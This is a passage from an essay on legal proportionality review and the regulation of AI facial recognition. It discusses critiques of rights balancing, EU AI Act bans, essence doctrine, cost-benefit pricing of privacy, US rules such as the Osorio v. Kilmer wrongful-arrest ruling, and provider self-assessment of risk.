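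For the many systems whose stakes fall between those of a post sorter and a police camera, a regulator could check a random sample. If each system took one auditor two weeks, about nineteen auditors could examine all 433 systems in the Dutch auditors' count within a year, and two could examine a tenth of them. Agencies would not know which assessments the regulator would read, so they would have a reason to write each one properly. Publishing the assessments would add a check that takes less work, since even without access to the software, a journalist or a claimants' group can notice that an assessment omits an alternative.

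None of these reviewers can do much with an assessment in which officials describe risks and safeguards but commit to nothing. An auditor who reads that officials "will monitor wrongful refusals" has nothing to test. If officials write that they will stop using the system when wrongful refusals rise above 600 a year, she needs only the figure for the past twelve months to check whether they have passed that limit.

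## Is weighing rights defensible, or would fixed rules serve better?

An official who promises to stop using a system once wrongful refusals pass 600 a year has weighed the harm in advance and turned the result into a rule. Some legal philosophers would go much further and have judges apply fixed categories instead of weighing, because they doubt that anyone can rationally weigh a right against a public benefit. Their objections concern rights in general, and most predate police facial recognition, but they matter here because so many of the AI cases were decided at the balancing step.

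### Privacy and security share no scale

In 1988 US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia compared the weighing of unlike interests to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". His remark gave Petersen's *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* (2013) its title. In the illustrative city, nobody has a common unit for comparing the privacy lost in the million scans with the security gained from the 90 finds.

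The legal philosopher Francisco Urbina has developed this objection in detail. Mathews (2021), in *Rights in the Balance*, a review of Urbina's book, retells his example of a buyer choosing between a small, pretty house and a large, ugly one. The buyer has a reason to take either, but in Urbina's view she has no "conclusive reason" to prefer one overall, because extra rooms don't make a house prettier. She could toss a coin, follow a feeling or keep a promise to her mother, but she could not rationally judge one house better overall. A judge choosing between privacy and security would be in the same position.

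Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional scholar, thinks the talk of weights also hides a moral choice, and complains that the principle "pretends to be objective, neutral, and totally extraneous to any moral reasoning". Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, agrees that such a pretence would be a serious fault but denies that the test requires it. In a later reply to Urbina, *"Balancing as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication*, Möller explains that balancing privacy and security means making a moral argument about how much of each the state should protect. Even a common unit would not remove the need for that argument. If the state killed one healthy person to save five others with his organs, anyone could count both sides in lives, but the killing would still be disproportionate.

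Other defenders say that judges can compare things that have no common unit. Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, argues that balancing is rational because judges can give reasons for ranking an interference as light or serious. Virgílio Afonso da Silva, a Brazilian legal scholar, adds that judges compare concrete options rather than privacy and security in the abstract. For example, scanning one station for an hour to find a kidnapped child is plainly worth it, while recording every resident's journeys for a year to catch one bicycle thief plainly isn't.

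Urbina answers that such intuitions can be wrong. An argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang relies on them less. Applied here, it starts with the kidnapped child and changes the case a little at a time, adding a minute of scanning or making the search slightly less urgent. No single change seems big enough to stop a judge from being able to compare the two options, so the hard cases in the middle should be comparable too. A critic can reply that small changes add up, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time, and that some middle cases may have no definite answer.

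Chang thinks that in some hard cases neither option is better, yet the two aren't equal either, and she calls such options "on a par". Suppose a judge finds the city's cameras and its residents' privacy evenly matched. If the two were exactly equal, finding one more wanted person would decide the case in favor of the cameras, but most judges probably wouldn't change their minds over one person. Alexy's scale records such cases as ties, which hides the difference between being on a par and being equal. The outcome then depends on which side wins by default when the reasons don't settle the case.

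The objection is therefore stronger against assigning numerical weights than against weighing itself. It also gives no support to fixed rules. Mathews notes that Urbina's argument goes beyond the claim that courts are badly placed to judge these trade-offs. It implies that nobody can judge them. But a parliament that bans cameras except in searches for armed robbers has also chosen between privacy and security, and if its choice can be rational, a judge's can be too.

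### Do rights become one interest among many?

Some critics accept that judges can compare rights with public benefits, but think this removes what makes a right special. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that balancing deprives rights of their normative power. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin saw rights as trumps, which normally defeat ordinary public benefits, however large. Grégoire Webber objects that proportionality uses technical weights and "itself makes no claim to correctness in any morally significant way". On this view, if the state may scan a passer-by whenever enough other people benefit, she has only an interest that officials weigh against those benefits.

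Aharon Barak replies by separating the scope of a right from the protection it gets in a particular case. The passer-by keeps her whole right to private life whatever the judges decide, because they rule only on whether the state has justified this limit on it. The judges weigh the extra safety these cameras provide over the next best option against the extra intrusion, so they never decide that security as a whole outweighs privacy as a whole.

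Möller replies to a related objection by Tsakyrakis, that the test lets judges weigh interests that should not count. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights let Austria ban a film that mocked Christian beliefs, weighing free expression against the feelings of Catholics who did not have to watch it. Tsakyrakis thinks those feelings should have counted for nothing. Möller agrees, but says the judges should have excluded them at the legitimate aim step, so he blames the judges rather than the test. The same could be said of *Glukhin*, where the judges called the protester's offence minor but could have held that finding a peaceful lone protester was no reason to use the cameras at all.

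A weakness of Möller's defence is that if every bad ruling is the judges' fault, no ruling can count against the test, yet lawyers should judge a legal test partly by how ordinary judges apply it. But under the critics' alternative, a right always overrides other interests, so judges have to define it narrowly to leave room for ordinary policing. A passer-by might then lose her case at the outset because scanning her face does not count as limiting her right. If the right is wide but the state may limit it, the state at least has to justify the scan.

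### Too much discretion, or too much deference?

Critics complain both that balancing gives judges too much power and that judges use too little of it. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* attributes the most forceful version of the first complaint to Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a former German constitutional judge, who feared proportionality would take the central role away from elected legislators. Habermas thought that without rational standards judges weigh "either arbitrarily or unreflectively, according to customary standards and hierarchies". In the later essay *Total Freedom*, Tsakyrakis suggests that the method is popular because it eases judges' anxieties about their own legitimacy.

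The legal philosopher Mattias Kumm answers that judges who apply the test mainly assess reasons. He compares them to Socrates questioning Athenians about beliefs they took for granted. The procedure is meant to let anyone whose right the state limits demand a justification and dispute it. How well this works depends on how well judges explain their decisions. Germany's judges listed what makes police data analysis more or less intrusive, and campaigners now argue over how intrusive the new laws are by those criteria. When a court simply declares an effect negligible, campaigners have much less to dispute.

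Having to give reasons also constrains judges less than having to follow a text. Schauer, in *Balancing, Subsumption, and the Constraining Role of Legal Text*, accepts Alexy's claim that balancing can be rational but points out that rationality isn't the same as external constraint. *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology* (2021) rejects the claim that proportionality ignores rights, but concludes that it leaves room for arbitrary decisions.

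Fixed categories don't solve this problem by themselves, because constitutions state rights in broad terms and judges have to invent the categories. American judges decide free speech cases using categories such as "fighting words" and "limited public forum", which aren't in the US Constitution. Petersen also notes that courts can exercise considerable political power through formal categories. His example is *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract.

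Studies of outcomes give little support to the fear that proportionality review makes judges overactive. Petersen's *Proportionality and Judicial Activism* (2017) examined the constitutional courts of Canada, Germany and South Africa. It found that the test gives judges considerable discretion, but that institutional pressures kept all three courts from using it aggressively. Leon Trakman and colleagues found that, in the first decade of Canadian rulings after *Oakes*, most measures that failed the test did so at the necessity step. Dieter Grimm reports that the balancing step matters far more in Germany.

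Part of this difference comes from the stricter German wording of the necessity step, which lets doubtful measures reach the final one, as the Hesse and Hamburg data laws did.

The American evidence is a reason not to expect too much certainty from categories. Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard, the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored measure. Adam Winkler found that the government won about 30 per cent of federal rulings under this standard from 1990 to 2003, although lawyers used to say that no law survived it. The rate ranged from 22 per cent in free speech cases to 59 per cent in religious liberty cases. These figures cannot show which method is better, because they depend on which cases people bring.

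### Four rivals and four uses of facial recognition

The table applies four alternatives to the same four police actions. "No answer" means judges would then have to weigh the case.

| Police action | Ban with exceptions (EU AI Act) | Untouchable core of the right (EU Charter) | Cost-benefit analysis | US constitutional rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a street for an armed robber | Allowed with approval, if national law permits | No answer | Depends on the price of a scan | Probably no limit |
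| Scan a street for a man wanted for harassment | Forbidden | No answer | Depends on the price of a scan | Probably no limit |
| Use live cameras to find a peaceful protester | Forbidden | Probably no answer | Probably rejected, because the benefit is tiny | Unclear |
| Arrest a man only because software matched him to bank footage | Forbidden once the rules for high-risk systems apply | No answer | Probably rejected, because a check is cheap | Forbidden, under *Osorio v. Kilmer* |

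### Bans

A ban removes the need to argue each case. Article 5 of the AI Act bars police from using live facial recognition on a street to find a man wanted for harassment, so they don't have to prepare evidence to justify the scan, and no passer-by has to sue to challenge it.

A ban also rules out uses that its drafters might have wanted to allow. London's live facial recognition cameras found a man who had been wanted for harassment for almost ten years. An EU force could not have used the technology to look for him, however quiet the street or accurate the software.

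*AI Facial Recognition Technology Under Scrutiny in Florida Lawsuit* reports that some US jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition, while others require corroborating evidence. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which both had bans, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

The EU's legislators had to weigh rights against security to decide which exceptions to the ban to allow. According to the Act's preamble, the exceptions serve a public interest whose importance "outweighs the risks". In 2021 the Commission proposed allowing searches for suspects in 32 kinds of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to remove the exceptions, but the final law allows searches for 16 kinds of offence and raises the threshold to four years. Elected politicians have a good claim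 to make that choice, but they made it by bargaining. The Act also still requires a proportionality judgment for each permitted search.

### An untouchable core

The EU Charter protects the essence of each right from any limit. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of people's electronic communications violates the essence of the right to private life. Judges who find such a violation don't need to weigh the law's benefits, because even a large number of foiled attacks could not justify it. Germany's Constitutional Court protects a similar core of private life. In 2004 it held that police who bug a home must stop listening when a conversation becomes intimate.

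The protection of a right's essence rarely decides a case about identification. The judges who held that fingerprints on identity cards left the essence intact would probably say the same of a one-second face scan in the street. A network that recorded everyone's movements all day might violate the essence, but the concept does not settle the cases between these extremes.

Finding the core also involves judging how serious an interference is. The Court of Justice held in 2014 that storing records of who called whom left the core, or essence, intact because the records did not contain what people said. Two years later it accepted that such records can reveal information "no less sensitive" than the content. In Alexy's view, the core is whatever remains protected after proper balancing. If he is right, the core adds nothing to the balancing step. Even if he is wrong, judges still have to decide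 how much intrusion is too much, using the same factors they would use in balancing.

### Cost-benefit analysis

A cost-benefit analyst puts a price on every effect and approves the cameras if the total is positive. This quickly exposes waste, such as the railway trial that produced no arrests, and shows which assumption matters most.

Suppose, with invented prices, that the city's cameras cost £100,000 to run and prevent 50 robberies, each valued at £10,000, while causing ten wrongful stops, each valued at £500. Before counting any harm from the scans themselves, the city gains £395,000, or 39.5 pence for each of the million people scanned. Raising the value placed on the harm of being scanned from 39 to 40 pence per person would therefore be enough to make the cameras no longer worthwhile.

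Nobody knows that price, and it may not be stable. In a study published in 2013, Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either an untraceable $10 gift card or a $12 card that let the researchers link purchases to them, then offered to swap. About half of those who started with the untraceable card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who started with the traceable card gave up two dollars for privacy. People seem to value privacy more when they already have it, so an analyst's answer will depend on whether she asks what residents would pay to avoid the cameras or what they would accept to allow them.

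The total also doesn't depend on who bears the cost. Ten wrongful stops cost £5,000 whether they fall on ten random people or mostly on one ethnic minority. Analysts can give extra weight to disadvantaged groups, but they have to choose the weight. They also have to decide that a robber's lost income doesn't count as a cost of catching him, which is the judgment courts make at the legitimate aim step. So the method still requires a proportionality judgment, but puts much of it into a price that few residents will see.

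### American rules and *Osorio v. Kilmer*

American courts have no general proportionality doctrine, and Ferreres Comella, in *Beyond the Principle of Proportionality*, discusses why they usually leave out the final balancing step. In police cases, courts first ask whether the officers carried out a search or a seizure. What people show in public usually gets no protection, so scanning faces on a street may not count as a search, in which case the police would not have to justify it under the constitutional rule on searches. Long-term tracking might be different, because the US Supreme Court held in 2018 that police normally need a warrant for a week of a phone's location records.

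The rules can also produce odd results. In 1990 the Supreme Court upheld a Michigan drunk-driving roadblock where police had arrested about 1.6 per cent of the drivers they stopped. Ten years later it rejected Indianapolis's drug roadblocks, where police had arrested about 9 per cent, because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. Distinguishing roadblocks by purpose is quick, but it makes effectiveness irrelevant. The court arrived at that distinction partly by weighing, since in 1990 it had openly compared the state's interest with the intrusion on drivers.

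A recent Kentucky ruling shows a fixed rule at its best. In 2024 police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after facial recognition software matched him with the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank, and he sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials who have not broken clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no trial has yet settled what he did to check the match.

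A court can apply this rule without knowing how accurate the software is, because it only has to find out whether the officer had other evidence. In the illustrative city, the rule requires only a short police check for each alert from the better program, and it prevents most of the wrongful arrests from the worse one, whose alerts are mostly wrong. A fixed rule makes most sense when, as here, weighing each case would nearly always lead to the same answer. The EU's AI Act contains much the same rule, which forbids police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a face match alone.

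A rule that police need other evidence besides a face-recognition match before making an arrest doesn't limit whom they may scan or put on a watchlist. Its protection also depends on what counts as other evidence. The software picks people who look like the suspect, so a witness who sees the photograph of an innocent lookalike may well pick him too. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit agreed in 2024 not to arrest people based on a photo line-up that came straight from a face search.

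A judge can't apply the rule to a match that the police conceal, either. The ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, wrote to three Maryland police departments and accused the police of hiding a false match when they applied for warrants against Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who says she spent six months in detention. The group counts her as the fourteenth person publicly known to have been arrested in the United States because of a false match. In the Kentucky case, the judge saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had explained how he identified Osorio.

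The judge did not need to weigh liberty against crime control because earlier judges had done so. American police generally need probable cause for an arrest, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. In 1949 the Supreme Court called this standard "the best compromise that has been found" between protecting citizens and enforcing the law.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

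Most AI systems fall outside the EU's bans, and the AI Act sorts these by risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, makes many of the important judgments about high-risk systems. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) found that the Commission's original proposal spread moral choices among many actors, who would decide, for example, which idea of fairness to use, how to combine harms into one figure and how much risk to accept. Under the proposal, most providers of high-risk systems would certify themselves. Orwat and colleagues warn that these moral choices may lack democratic legitimacy.

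The final Act has the same weakness. The provider must reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and most providers still check their own compliance. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of facial recognition, the software at one setting kept within the limit suggested in police guidance on average, but not for black women. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the average or the worst-affected group counts, and a company selling the software has an interest in choosing the average.

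There is a case for this arrangement, because providers know their systems best and regulators can inspect the data and code and withdraw a dangerous product. Public bodies aren't impartial either, since police forces judge their own cameras. But a passer-by who sues can make the police defend their judgment in court, whereas the supplier doesn't have to justify to her the error rate it deemed acceptable.

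Risk categories can also miss dangerous uses. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, point out that an agency may escape the duties for high-risk systems if its software isn't on the list, even when using it severely affects people's rights. They would use the proportionality principle to help fill this gap.

Legislators could keep the risk categories but make the decisive choice themselves, for example by fixing the highest false-alert rate that any group may face. To choose the rate, they would have to weigh wrongful stops against missed suspects, but they would do it in public and voters could hold them accountable for it.
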